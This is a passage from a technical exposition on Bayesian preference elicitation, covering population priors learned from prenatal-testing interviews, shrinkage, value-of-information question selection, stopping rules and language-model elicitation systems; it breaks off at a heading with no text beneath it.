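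A structure with many parameters spreads its probability over many possible databases, so it scores well only if the extra parameters improve the fit a great deal. Hidden types make the integral intractable. The analyst instead fills in the hidden quantities to get a completed data set $D_c$, for which the integral has an exact solution, and then corrects for the filling in, using the best-fitting parameters $\tilde{\psi}$:

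$$P(D \mid s) \approx \frac{P(D \mid \tilde{\psi}, s)}{P(D_c \mid \tilde{\psi}, s)}\; P(D_c \mid s)$$

The search for a good structure starts from a random one. Each step adds an attribute to a group, removes one, or creates a new group, then refits the model and keeps the change if it raises the score. The search is repeated from other starting points to avoid ending at a poor solution.

### What 51 women's answers revealed

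The real data came from interviews that Miriam Kuppermann's team conducted at a prenatal diagnosis centre at the University of California, San Francisco. The team recruited women from a counseling session for those who had not yet decided which test to have, or in some cases whether to have one. Chajewska and Koller used the 51 of 70 women who completed the interview. Each rated 22 outcomes twice, once with the standard gamble and once on a visual analogue scale, a line on which the person marks how good an outcome is. The two methods are known to give very different numbers, so Chajewska and Koller treated the answers as two separate databases. (Why elicitation methods disagree is a question for those who study noisy answers.)

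They tried models with one, two and three types. Three types scored best in both databases, and models in which each type could group the attributes differently scored higher than models with the same groups for everyone. The table gives the highest-scoring structures, with brackets around attributes that share a subutility. The coefficient counts follow from the number of values each attribute has. Type 1 in one column need not contain the same women as type 1 in the other.

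| Type | Visual analogue scale | Coefficients | Standard gamble | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | knowledge + fetal health + loss + later pregnancy + test | 9 | knowledge + test + fetal health + (loss, later pregnancy) | 11 |
| 2 | knowledge + (fetal health, loss) + later pregnancy + test | 11 | knowledge + test + (fetal health, loss) + (loss, later pregnancy) | 13 |
| 3 | (knowledge, fetal health, loss) + (loss, later pregnancy, test) | 33 | (knowledge, test) + (test, fetal health) + (fetal health, loss) + (loss, later pregnancy) | 19 |

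Some of these groups make sense. For example, loss and later pregnancy share a subutility in all three standard-gamble types, as the point about miscarriage would suggest. Earlier researchers had used linear regression to look for simple additive structure in such data and found little, so a method that allows interactions was an advance. Chajewska and Koller say that the database is too small to establish that these structures are the true ones.

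The third visual-analogue type has 33 coefficients, but each woman rated only 22 outcomes, so no woman's own answers could determine hers. The type's Gaussian also has 561 variances and covariances, and the only data for estimating them come from the fraction of the 51 women who belong to the type. Most of the information about them must therefore come from the researchers' prior. The search did not try more than three types, so the success of three does not show that there are exactly three.

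Chajewska and Koller's simulations are another reason for doubt. They generated populations with known utility structures over three attributes and 12 outcomes, then checked how many people the method needed to recover those structures. With a single type, it found a fully additive structure after at most two people, which mostly reflects its built-in preference for simple structures. It needed 100 to 750 people when the utility function was a sum of terms over two overlapping pairs of attributes, and 200 to 500 when all three attributes interacted. With two types, it needed 1,000 to 5,000 people to get the structures right or nearly right. With 10 to 100 people, it always returned one fully additive type and one in which all three attributes interacted, regardless of the true structures.

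A sample of 51 women falls in that last range, and the real problem had five attributes, not three. The visual-analogue result looks rather like the simulated artefact, with one fully additive type and one type made of two large groups. This database can't establish that different kinds of women combine these attributes in different ways, though they may well do so. In the companion paper, which uses data from the same 51 women to choose questions, Chajewska and colleagues dropped the types and correlations and used an uncorrelated Gaussian, because the database was too small to learn anything more complex reliably.

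The same simulations support shrinkage more firmly. Chajewska and Koller compared their estimate of a person's coefficients with least squares, which uses only that person's answers. The shrunken estimate had a lower error with one type and with two, and its error fell faster as the number of people in the database grew. The test favoured their method, because the simulated people came from exactly the kind of population the model assumes.

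### The cost of shrinkage to unusual people

Shrinkage lowers the average error across a population but raises it for some members. Suppose the utility of H has a standard deviation of 0.1 among patients and answers have a standard error of 0.1, so the estimate is halfway between the answer and the group mean. The typical (root-mean-square) error across all patients falls from 0.1 to 0.07. But a patient whose true utility is 0.9, in a group with a mean of 0.6, gets an estimate of 0.75 on average, with a typical error of 0.16. Shrinkage here increases the typical error for everyone whose true utility is more than 1.73 standard deviations from the mean, which is about one patient in twelve if the Gaussian is right. If the population has more extreme people than a Gaussian allows, shrinkage makes the estimates worse for more patients, and by a larger amount.

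Chajewska and Koller reply that the same model identifies these people. It gives the probability of any set of answers, so an adviser can notice that a client is an outlier and ask her more questions, in case fatigue or a misunderstanding produced the odd answers. The extra questions help. If the patient above answers 0.9 four times and the errors are independent, the estimate rises from 0.75 to 0.84. But the check works only on outcomes the adviser has asked about, and the purpose of a prior is to avoid asking about most of them. A woman with ordinary views on miscarriage and very unusual ones on termination will go unnoticed if the adviser asks only about miscarriage.

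With only one recorded utility per outcome, the only evidence of error is that an answer departs from the decomposition. If a woman has a settled preference that her type's subutilities cannot express, the model treats it as noise and smooths it away. Repeating the question would distinguish a real preference from noise, because a real preference would come up again.

Some unusual people may be missing from the database. Kuppermann's team recruited women who were undecided, so women who had already decided, perhaps because of strong views about disability or abortion, were less likely to be in the sample. The prior then underestimates how common such views are.

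The Gaussian also gives some probability to impossible utilities. On a scale from 0 for the woman's own death to 1 for a healthy baby and full knowledge throughout, a utility can't exceed 1. Chajewska and colleagues cut the curve off at 0 and 1 and expect the part outside to be negligible in general. It is negligible for curves centered in the middle of the scale, but not for those near the top, where many lesser harms fall because death is the zero point. A Gaussian with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has 16% of its area above 1, and cutting that off lowers the mean to 0.87. This could change a close decision, so the adviser should use the mean of the curve after it is cut off.

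### Grouping people by the advice they need

The 1998 paper on classification used Kuppermann's interviews without estimating a density. Chajewska, Getoor and their co-workers sorted women by which strategy was best for them, and measured the difference between two utility functions by what a person would lose by following advice meant for somebody else. If $s^*_v$ is the best strategy for a person with utility function $v$, the utility loss to a person with utility function $u$ who follows it is

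$$UL(u, v) = EU_u(s^*_u) - EU_u(s^*_v)$$

If a patient who values H at 0.9 and another who values it at 0.5 each followed the advice meant for the other, the first would lose 0.15 and the second 0.25. The distance between them is the average of the two losses, 0.2. Patients who value H at 0.1 and 0.7 are at distance zero because both should have surgery, even though they feel very differently about H.

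The procedure starts with every utility function in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Each final cluster has a prototype, the member whose best strategy loses the least utility when applied to the others. The adviser gives a new client the strategy that is best for her cluster's prototype. To find her cluster, the adviser asks a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether she prefers one outcome to another or to a gamble with a stated chance of success. The researchers excluded questions whose cut-off fell very close to a recorded utility, because people find those the hardest to answer.

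They applied this to the 55 women with complete answers, in a simplified model with 22 outcomes, and repeated it for mothers of different ages. Only four of the 18 strategies the model allowed were best for any of the women at any age. Placing a teenager took at most six questions and placing a 45-year-old at most five, compared with 22 standard gambles for a full interview. The most informative question for teenagers was about having an affected child without any testing. At 45, attitudes to miscarriage and abortion mattered more. The error on women left out of the fitting was larger for 45-year-olds, whose best strategy is more sensitive to small differences in utility.

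This approach needs no Gaussians and no decomposition, so it avoids most of the estimates that data from 51 or 55 women cannot support. However, it only covers a single decision. If a safer test becomes available, the analyst has to build new clusters and new questions, while a density over the utilities of outcomes carries over unchanged. The clusters also give no measure of how wrong the advice might be. Each woman is assigned the utilities of her cluster's prototype, which is complete shrinkage. Chajewska and colleagues made this criticism themselves in 2000, noting that the earlier method offered no guarantee about the loss from its final recommendation.

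### Later population models

Marketing researchers had meanwhile reached a similar model from another direction. In hierarchical Bayes, which became their standard method in the 1990s, each consumer's coefficients come from a population distribution, usually a single Gaussian, and the analyst estimates the population and the individuals together. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, write the resulting estimate as

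$$\hat{w} = (I - B)\,w_{\text{own}} + B\,\mu$$

where $w_{\text{own}}$ is the estimate from the consumer's own data and $\mu$ is the population mean. The matrix $B$ is close to the identity when the consumer has made few choices and close to zero when there are many. The formula is exact for numerical ratings with Gaussian errors and approximate for choices. This is the same balance that Chajewska and Koller strike. Hierarchical Bayes differs in learning from ordinary choices, which are much easier to collect than standard gambles, and in carrying forward its uncertainty about the population instead of settling on one best fit.

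Liu and Zhang tested several versions on the yogurt purchases of 98 consumers who chose among four brands, predicting each person's last three purchases from the earlier ones. A model that gave everyone the same tastes assigned the brand actually bought a typical probability of 0.32 (the geometric mean over purchases). A hierarchical Bayes model that drew each person's tastes from a single Gaussian raised this to 0.48. Neither a population of several types nor a more flexible prior that learns the number of types did better, so most of the gain came from allowing tastes to differ between people. These predictions of unseen purchases give no support to hidden types, although choosing yogurt is very different from deciding about prenatal testing.

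They also tried a neural network that other researchers had trained on a very large number of artificial data sets. It reached 0.52, mainly by doing better for people with 11 to 40 purchases, while hierarchical Bayes did better for those with fewer or more. Liu and Zhang attribute the network's advantage to the Gaussian prior, which distorts the estimates of atypical consumers. That explanation fits the worry about unusual people, and five of the 98 consumers account for about 91% of the difference, but five people are weak evidence. The network predicts choices without producing a density over anyone's utilities, so it can't replace the prior in a calculation of expected utility.

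Gaussian processes, another later method, remove the need to choose groups of attributes. They give the utilities of all outcomes a joint Gaussian distribution, in which outcomes with more similar attributes have more strongly correlated utilities. A similar rule for people gives more weight to answers from those whose age and circumstances are close to the client's. The analyst still has to decide what makes two outcomes or two people similar, and estimates are still pulled toward the average.

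How much other people's answers help depends on how many questions each person has answered. *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (2026) compares three ways of estimating preferences from a camera survey in which each person made 16 choices. With few choices per person, estimates from one person's choices alone were poor, and a broad prior fixed in advance did best. The prior learned from the other respondents helped only once each person had made enough choices. With very little data per person, an analyst cannot separate real differences in taste from noise, and so cannot learn how strongly to shrink each person's estimate toward the group average. Some recent methods don't use other people's answers. *Preference Construction* (2025) starts, for simplicity, from a uniform distribution over every preference model it allows, and relies entirely on the client's own comparisons.

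When there are no earlier clients to learn from, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, ask a language model to estimate a person's trade-offs, such as what a Swiss commuter would pay to save an hour of travel, and convert the replies into the means of a Gaussian prior. On seven data sets about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, this prior predicted people's choices with an accuracy 5 to 40 percentage points higher than a prior centred on zero. Judged by the probabilities it gave to people's actual choices, it did about as well as a survey of 6 to 40 people, depending on the data set.

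The language model was much worse at judging how much people vary. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for plausible ranges on the data set they used for development, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before a person's choices would update the prior at a reasonable speed, so they set the spread themselves. A survey of 25 people estimated the means at least as well as the language model did on all seven data sets. Fifty-one women may therefore be enough for a useful estimate of average utilities, though they are far too few to reveal types, correlations and the structure of each type's preferences.

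## Updating the density and choosing which question to ask

The doctor starts with a density learned from earlier patients and revises it as the new patient answers questions. Each answer takes time and effort, so the doctor has to choose questions that could change the recommendation, and stop when further answers are unlikely to help.

### What an answer does to the density

Under Bayes' rule, the doctor multiplies the height of the density at each possible utility $u$ by the probability that a patient with that utility would give the answer $r$, then rescales the result so that its total area is one:

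$$P(u\mid r)=\frac{P(r\mid u)\,P(u)}{\int P(r\mid u')\,P(u')\,du'}$$

Suppose the doctor starts with a flat density for the utility of H and asks whether the patient would take a gamble with a 0.75 chance of full health rather than live with H. If patients never make mistakes, everyone who refuses has a utility above 0.75. A refusal therefore leaves a flat density from 0.75 to 1, with a mean of 0.875, and an acceptance leaves a flat density from 0 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.375.

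*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) allows for mistaken answers. If patients answer wrongly one time in ten, a refusal multiplies the density by 0.9 above 0.75 and by 0.1 below it. No utility is ruled out, so later answers can undo the effect of a mistake. However, the number of pieces in the density can double with every answer, reaching 1,024 after ten. The program then has to drop the least probable pieces or fit a simpler curve.

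### The value of one question

In the original example, where H is worth 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability, an error-free answer to the same question is worth 0.075. Only patients who refuse the gamble gain, because those who accept would have had surgery anyway.

If answers are wrong one time in ten, the question's value falls to 0.055. For an error rate $e$, the value here is 0.075 − 0.2$e$, which falls to zero when $e$ is 0.375. At that rate, a refusal raises the mean utility of H only to 0.75, so the doctor has no reason to change the recommendation.

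### An interview that follows the decision

Chajewska and colleagues built this calculation into a program that alternates between analysing the decision and questioning the client. Starting from the prior, it repeats four steps:

1. Find the best strategy, using the mean utility of each outcome under the current density.
2. Estimate the expected loss from stopping now and recommending that strategy.
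3. If the loss is below a threshold chosen in advance, stop. Otherwise, find the standard-gamble question with the highest value of information and ask it.
4. Condition the density on the answer and return to the first step.

An ordinary standard gamble interview stays with one outcome until it finds the indifference point. This program asks about whichever outcome matters most at the time, so consecutive questions often concern different outcomes.

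The expected loss in the second step compares the recommended strategy $s$ with the strategy $s^*_u$ that would be best if the client's utility function were $u$:

$$L(s)=\mathbb{E}_u\big[EU_u(s^*_u)-EU_u(s)\big]$$

The program currently recommends surgery for the patient. Surgery loses 0.15 if H is worth 0.9 and nothing if H is worth 0.5, so the expected loss is 0.075. This is the value of perfect information, so no series of questions can be worth more. If the operation succeeded 87% of the time, the expected loss would be only 0.015. With a threshold of 0.02, the program would recommend surgery without asking anything. In problems with many outcomes, the program estimates the expected loss by drawing utility functions at random from the density, finding the best strategy for each and averaging the current recommendation's shortfalls.

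The third step considers a question about an outcome $o$ and a chance $p$ of the best outcome, which Chajewska and colleagues call the split point. The expected utility after the answer is

$$P(u_o>p)\,EU(s_{>}\mid u_o>p)+P(u_o\le p)\,EU(s_{\le}\mid u_o\le p)$$

where $s_{>}$ and $s_{\le}$ are the best strategies after each answer. Subtracting the expected utility of the current recommendation gives the value of the question. This ignores any questions that might follow, because the full calculation over all sequences of questions is intractable.

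The program treats every answer as correct, so a single mistake can permanently rule out the true value. If H is worth 0.9 to a patient who wrongly accepts the gamble at 0.75, the density falls to zero above 0.75, and the patient loses 0.15 by having surgery. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) gives the same warning about its questioning method, in which a wrong answer can exclude the true utility function from all later stages. If the update allowed for a 10% error rate, one wrong acceptance would lower the probability that H is worth 0.9 from 0.5 to 0.1, and two correct refusals would raise it back to 0.9.

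### Why only ties between strategies matter

Chajewska and colleagues prove that the program needs to check only a few split points when choosing a question, even though the split point could be any number between 0 and 1.

Suppose first that the density treats the utilities of different outcomes as independent. If we plot a strategy's expected utility against the utility of one outcome, we get a straight line whose slope is the probability that the strategy leads to that outcome. In the patient's case, surgery is a flat line at 0.75, and living with H is a line that rises from 0 to 1. They cross where the utility of living with H is 0.75. At each point, the highest line gives the best available expected utility. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) uses the same construction for software assistants, but replaces the utility of an outcome with the probability that a user needs something.

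An upper edge made of straight lines can only bend upwards, so the average of its heights at two points is never below its height at the average of the points. An answer therefore cannot, on average, lower the expected utility of the best choice. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) derives this result for software assistants, provided that the same acts are available before and after the question and that the assistant will switch acts when the answer favours another one. An assistant that won't switch gains nothing by asking, like a doctor who will operate whatever the patient says.

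The best split point is always at a crossing. If the doctor asks about the gamble at 0.6 and recommends living with H to everyone who refuses, patients whose utility for H is between 0.6 and 0.75 will be advised to live with H, although surgery would be better for them. Moving the split to 0.75 gives every patient the better of the two options. If the density is flat, questions at 0.6 and 0.9 are each worth 0.02, while the question at 0.75 is worth 0.031.

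More strategies produce more crossings, but the program can ignore most of them. As the split point moves up, the mean utility rises in both the group above it and the group below it. Two straight lines cross at most once, so a strategy that stops being the best for one group cannot become the best for that group again. If $n$ strategies are each best for some value of the utility, the program has at most $2n-1$ split points to check.

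The number of strategies that are best for some value of the utility is also manageable. Suppose a test has ten possible results and the patient chooses between two treatments after each, which gives 1,024 possible strategies. As the utility of one outcome rises, the better treatment after any given result changes at most once, so at most 11 of these strategies are ever best. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, in general, the number of such strategies is no larger than the number of nodes in the decision tree, all of which the program has to go through anyway to find the best strategy.

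### Allowing for correlated utilities

Utilities for similar outcomes are usually positively correlated, so an answer about one also changes the expected values of the others. If the density is Gaussian, the means of the other utilities are linear functions of the utility being asked about. Each strategy's expected utility is therefore still linear in it, and the same search works.

The first answer removes part of the Gaussian, so the remaining density is no longer Gaussian. Chajewska and colleagues approximate the remaining density of the utility they asked about with a new Gaussian, and keep the linear relationship between that utility and the others unchanged. For example, suppose two utilities each have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, with a correlation of 0.5. An answer that puts the first above 0.6 raises its mean to 0.68 and reduces its standard deviation to 0.06. The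 mean of the second rises to 0.64, and its standard deviation falls only to 0.092.

If the population has several types, the program chooses its next question as though the density were a single Gaussian, then updates the probability of each type by Bayes' rule. These approximations can lead it to ask a less useful question, but they do not affect the decision to stop, because Chajewska and colleagues calculate the expected loss from the density itself.

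### The test on 51 women

Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on the 51 utility functions from the San Francisco prenatal interviews, using five-fold cross-validation. They divided the women into five groups, learned the prior from four and tested the program on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test group. Because age affects the risk of Down's syndrome, they ran the procedure for every maternal age, assuming that a woman's utilities would be the same at any age. The table gives the range of each average across these ages.

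| Threshold for expected loss | Average number of questions | Fewest and most questions | Average loss after the last question | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 2 and 16 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Stricter (0.02) | 5.9–9.0 | 3 and 16 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

A full interview would cover 108 outcomes and need several questions about each, so either threshold saves a lot of time. The questions should also be fairly easy, because the program looks for the point where two strategies tie, which is often far from the woman's own indifference point. The first question was on average 0.41 away from her indifference point and the third 0.13 away, with an average distance of 0.21 over 20 questions.

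The largest losses are a reason to prefer the stricter threshold. On a scale from the woman's own death to the best outcome, a loss of 0.28 is equivalent to a drop of 28 percentage points in the chance of the best outcome. The threshold limits the average loss over all the utility functions that the density still allows, so a woman with unusual utilities can lose much more. The program usually predicted a higher loss than actually occurred, so it tended to ask too many questions.

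The test treated the recorded utilities as the truth, and the simulated answers always agreed with them. It therefore measured how quickly the program can find a good strategy when every answer is correct. In a real interview, a single wrong answer could exclude the woman's true utility function. The prior was an uncorrelated Gaussian, so an answer about one miscarriage outcome had no effect on the expected utility of another. A prior with reliable correlations might have needed fewer questions.

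### Reducing entropy instead of expected loss

Abbas (2004), in *Entropy methods for adaptive utility elicitation*, chooses the question that most reduces the entropy of the joint distribution of a person's utilities. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. For separate possibilities with probabilities $p_i$, it is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

As in a game of twenty questions, an error-free yes-or-no answer removes the most entropy, one bit, when both answers are equally likely. Abbas uses this principle to minimise the expected number of questions needed to measure the utilities of a ranked list of outcomes.

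When the doctor has a particular decision to make, the entropy rule can select the wrong question. With a flat density for H, it selects the gamble at 0.5, and the answer provides one bit of information. But a refusal raises the mean utility of H only to 0.75, equal to that of surgery, and an acceptance lowers it to 0.25. Surgery remains a best choice after either answer, so the question has no value for this decision. The question at 0.75 provides only 0.81 bits but increases the expected utility of the decision by 0.031.

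The entropy rule can be applied without knowing the options, whereas the value of information can be calculated only for a decision that the analyst has already described. The entropy rule is therefore useful to an adviser who is measuring utilities for several future decisions, or who does not yet know which treatments will be available.

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that falls between the two. Its program, which recommends investment portfolios, chooses the question expected to reduce uncertainty about how the user would rank the available portfolios. For the patient, this rule chooses the question at 0.75, because the answer settles whether surgery ranks above living with H. The question at 0.5 removes only 0.31 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty about that ranking. But the rule ignores how much better one option is than another, so a program that uses it may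 ask questions just to order two nearly equal options, or two that the user would never choose.

### Looking several questions ahead

A rule that evaluates questions one at a time can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the doctor has a flat density for the utility of H and patients answer wrongly one time in ten. A quarter of patients have a utility for H above 0.75, so 22.5% of all patients correctly refuse the gamble at 0.75, while another 7.5% refuse it by mistake. Among those who refuse, the mean utility of H is exactly 0.75, equal to the utility of surgery. The question is therefore worth nothing, and no other single question about H does better.

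Yet asking twice is worthwhile. If the errors are independent, the mean utility of H after two refusals is 0.857, so the doctor should recommend living with H. Since 21% of patients refuse twice, asking twice is worth 0.0225. The doctor can ask again only after a refusal, which takes 1.3 questions on average.

Boutilier takes account of such combinations by treating the interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice in which the person choosing cannot observe the true state directly. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. At each step, the program either makes a recommendation, which ends the interview, or asks a question $q$ at a cost $c(q)$. Without the discount factor that Boutilier also includes, the value of having density $P$ is

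$$V(P)=\max\Big\{\max_d EU(d,P),\ \max_q\Big[\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,V(P_r)-c(q)\Big]\Big\}$$

where $d$ is a possible decision and $P_r$ is the density after answer $r$. Because $V$ appears on both sides, the value of a question includes the value of any later questions that its answer makes worthwhile. The program stops when no plan for further questions is worth its cost.

Boutilier illustrates the difference with seven outcomes. Six of them form a ring. The user likes one pair of neighbours, with utilities between 0.9 and 1, and the other four are worth less than 0.1. Each of the six pairs is equally likely to be the one the user likes. Each pair has a decision that leads to one or the other of its outcomes. A seventh decision always leads to the seventh outcome, which is safe and has a mean utility of 0.75.

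Even if the first question shows that the user likes one particular outcome in the ring, that outcome could belong to either of two pairs. The best risky decision then has an expected utility of 0.725, which is less than the safe decision's 0.75. No single question can change the recommendation, so a program that values questions one at a time asks nothing and recommends the safe decision. If answers are error-free, two or three well-chosen questions identify the pair and raise the expected utility from 0.75 to 0.95. Boutilier's deduction of 0.02 per question reduces that gain by at most 0.06.

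The stopping rule of Chajewska and colleagues would not end this interview immediately, because the expected loss of 0.20 is far above their threshold. But every question has a one-step value of zero, so their program would have no basis for choosing which one to ask. Looking two questions ahead would solve the problem here.

Planning the whole interview is much harder. Boutilier's program took more than three hours to estimate $V$ in advance for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions. It could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. But the estimates were rough, and the program often chose nonsensical questions or got stuck in a loop. Boutilier calls the results preliminary. The ring example proves that a one-step rule can fail, but it doesn't show how often such rules fail in ordinary decisions.

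The burden a question places on the user also affects whether it is worth asking. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses a simple setup in which a language model must satisfy $n$ yes-or-no preferences. It asks about $k$ of them and guesses the rest. If it gets $B$ wrong, the user's utility is $n-k-B$, so a question lowers utility as much as a wrong guess. Under this formula, asking about a preference unrelated to the others is never worthwhile, because a guess is wrong at most half the time. But suppose three preferences always go together and either answer is equally likely. Guessing gets 1.5 of them wrong on average, so one question that settles all three is worth asking. The paper also tries other ratios of burden to benefit.

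### Questions that are also recommendations

A standard gamble asks about an imaginary drug. An adviser can instead show the client a few real options and ask which they prefer. In 2010 Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier analysed sets of options that serve as both a question and a shortlist. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) uses their measure, the expected utility of selection, to advise people on how to change their circumstances so that an algorithm decides in their favour. For a set of options $S$, it is

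$$EUS(S)=\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\max_{x\in S}EU_u(x)\Big]$$

This is the average utility of the client's favourite option in the set. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have either of two utility functions, and three treatments have these utilities:

| Treatment | First utility function | Second utility function | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

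A and B have the highest means, but a shortlist of those two has an expected utility of selection of only 0.65, because B is never better than A. For a shortlist of A and C, it is 0.85. Asking the patient to choose between A and C is also the better question, since their choice reveals which utility function they have.

If clients choose without error, the best shortlist is always the best question of this kind. The adviser can recommend whichever option the client picks, so the expected utility after the answer is at least the expected utility of selection. Sometimes the adviser learns from the pick that an option outside the set is better still. Replacing each option in the set with the best recommendation after that option is picked gives a shortlist at least as good as the original question. An adviser who finds the best shortlist therefore doesn't need to search separately for the best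 question.

Checking every possible set to find the best one takes too long when there are many options. The adviser can instead start with one option and keep adding whichever most raises the expected utility of selection. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse* cites a guarantee that, when clients choose without error, the resulting set achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the highest possible value. The expected utility of selection is lower if clients sometimes pick the wrong option, but Viappiani and Boutilier proved a limit on the loss.

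Later researchers extended these methods to larger problems. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) names Viappiani and Boutilier's work as its most direct predecessor and notes that their approximate method considers only a small number of questions. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) cites a method based on the value of information that can handle hundreds of thousands of options. When there are too many options to list, the 2020 paper chooses questions by regret instead. Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* applies that approach to standard gambles without using a density.

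### Deciding when to stop

A stopping rule can limit the expected loss, weigh the value of another question against the time it takes, or limit the probability of a serious mistake. These rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose the patient refuses the gamble at 0.75 and answers are wrong one time in ten. Living with H is now the better choice, but there is a 10% probability that H is worth only 0.5 and the patient will lose 0.25. The expected loss is 0.025, so a doctor who stops only when it is below 0.02 would ask another question. Asking the same question again is worth 0.009, so a doctor who values the patient's time at more than that should stop. A doctor who accepts a 10% chance of a serious mistake would also stop.

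Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, limit the probability of a serious mistake. Their method is for the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people state how many times better one option is than another, and the analyst turns the answers into a "priority" for each option. Comparing every pair of 15 options would take 105 questions. After each answer, their program ranks the options and asks for a comparison between the top-ranked option and the highest-ranked option not yet compared with it. Once the top-ranked option has been compared with every other option, the program moves on to the second-ranked option.

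The program stops when the following sum is small enough:

$$\beta_\varepsilon=\sum_{j\ne\ell}F_\nu\left(-\frac{\hat{x}_\ell-\hat{x}_j-\log(1-\varepsilon)}{s\sqrt{R_{\ell j}}}\right)$$

Here $\hat{x}_\ell$ and $\hat{x}_j$ are the logarithms of the estimated priorities of the leader and another option, $s$ is the estimated size of the errors in people's answers, and $F_\nu$ is the cumulative Student *t* distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom. $R_{\ell j}$ is larger when the answers link two options less directly. For example, if two options are linked only because each has been compared with the same third option, it is 2, and comparing them directly lowers it to 2/3. Each term in the sum is the probability that choosing the leader over one particular option loses more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that option's priority. The sum is therefore an upper limit on the probability of losing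 more than that fraction of the best option's priority.

In simulations with a tolerance of 5% and a limit of two additional questions per option, this rule saved between 11% and 36% of the additional questions. When the program stopped because the probability of a loss above the tolerance was within the 10% limit, such losses occurred at most 9.5% of the time. Choosing questions based on earlier answers does not invalidate the calculation, because the choice depends on the user's preferences only through answers that are already in the data. But the calculation still requires the prior and the assumed pattern of errors to be about right. The priorities come from comparisons without gambles, so they cannot simply replace utilities when the options are risky.

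### Interviews with language models

A language model can conduct an interview in ordinary conversation, but it does not automatically keep a consistent density over the user's utilities. *BED-LLM* (2025), which applies Bayesian question selection to language models, points out that a question's expected information gain may not match the change in the model's uncertainty after it receives the answer. Letting the model decide what to ask also affects the interview, since models differ in which information they tend to seek. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) uses simulations to study how those tendencies affect a series of questions.

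In GUIDE, Tiwari and colleagues keep the density outside the language model. They represent it with 200 possible sets of weights on features such as risk and fees, each with its own probability. The language model writes the questions and interprets free-text answers, and GUIDE updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. A choice between two portfolios is only weak evidence, because the researchers assume that a user will choose a portfolio with a utility 0.2 higher than the other's only about 60% of the time.

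Three answers that each ruled out three quarters of the remaining weights would reduce a sample of 200 sets of weights to about three. GUIDE therefore renews its sample periodically and reapplies all the earlier answers. It stops when the uncertainty about the ranking has stayed low for several rounds, then recommends the portfolio with the highest expected utility.

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on simulated investors, using a prior based on a United States survey of real investors. In the early rounds, its recommendations had lower losses than those of two earlier systems and of language models working alone. Mixing different kinds of question made its later recommendations less stable. When question types are mixed, the program can favour a type whose expected information gain is large but rarely achieved. GUIDE corrects for this by tracking how much each type has actually reduced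 uncertainty.

*VISTA* (2026) uses a few survey answers to adapt a language model to a user's values, which it represents with a Gaussian. It chooses the question expected to reveal most about the user's answers to other questions, and stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal less than a set fraction of what the first was expected to reveal. The number of questions can therefore vary between users. But this stopping rule is based only on information and ignores how bad a mistake would be. If the patient's operation succeeded 99% of the time instead of 75%, far less would depend on the utility of H, but a rule of this kind would still result in the same number of questions.

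## Learning one's own tastes through a sequence of choices

An interview can only draw out what a person knows or can imagine. Someone who has never eaten a banana has to eat one to find out how much they like it, and that uses up a chance to eat something else.

In *Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot (1987) point out that people in standard decision theory revise their probabilities when they get new information but never their utilities. Their theory of adaptive utility allows both to be revised. A person compares the enjoyment they expected from an outcome with what they experience, then updates their beliefs about their utility function by Bayes' rule. In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot (1987) describe trying different goods and brands as an investment that yields information about one's own preferences.

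They also hoped that the theory would explain the Allais paradox and the way products go in and out of fashion. Houlding rejects both explanations. Allais's subjects choose between lotteries without experiencing any of the prizes, so they would have to learn their tastes just from being offered the choice. Houlding thinks fashions come mostly from real changes in what people like, and treats adaptive utility as a theory of how people should choose when they are unsure of their tastes.

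### States of mind

Houlding gives each possible utility function a label, θ, and calls it a state of mind. The name is a little misleading, because θ stands for the person's true preferences, which stay fixed while the person's beliefs about them change. The adaptive utility of an act is the same as Boutilier's expected expected utility, so mean utilities are enough for a single choice. Houlding and Coolen (2011) later published the theory in a statistics journal as *Adaptive utility and trial aversion*.

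In a sequence of choices, the averages change as the person learns. If total utility is the sum of the utilities from each choice, and every option stays open throughout, the best expected total from $n$ remaining choices is

$$V_n(P)=\max_d\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P[u(d\mid\theta)]+\mathbb{E}_z\big[V_{n-1}(P_z)\big]\Big\}, \qquad V_0=0$$

Here $P$ is the person's current distribution over states of mind, $z$ is what they learn from choosing $d$, and $P_z$ is their distribution afterwards. The first term is the enjoyment they expect now, and the second is all the enjoyment they expect later, when they will know more. Boutilier's formula for planning an interview has the same structure, except that a question yields information but no utility.

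The person works backwards, first finding the best last choice after every possible history. The number of histories grows quickly. In one of Houlding's examples, an engineer makes three decisions about a system that can fail in two ways, and there are 10,000 possible histories by the last decision. Houlding considers this growth the greatest obstacle to using the theory in practice.

### When to try the banana

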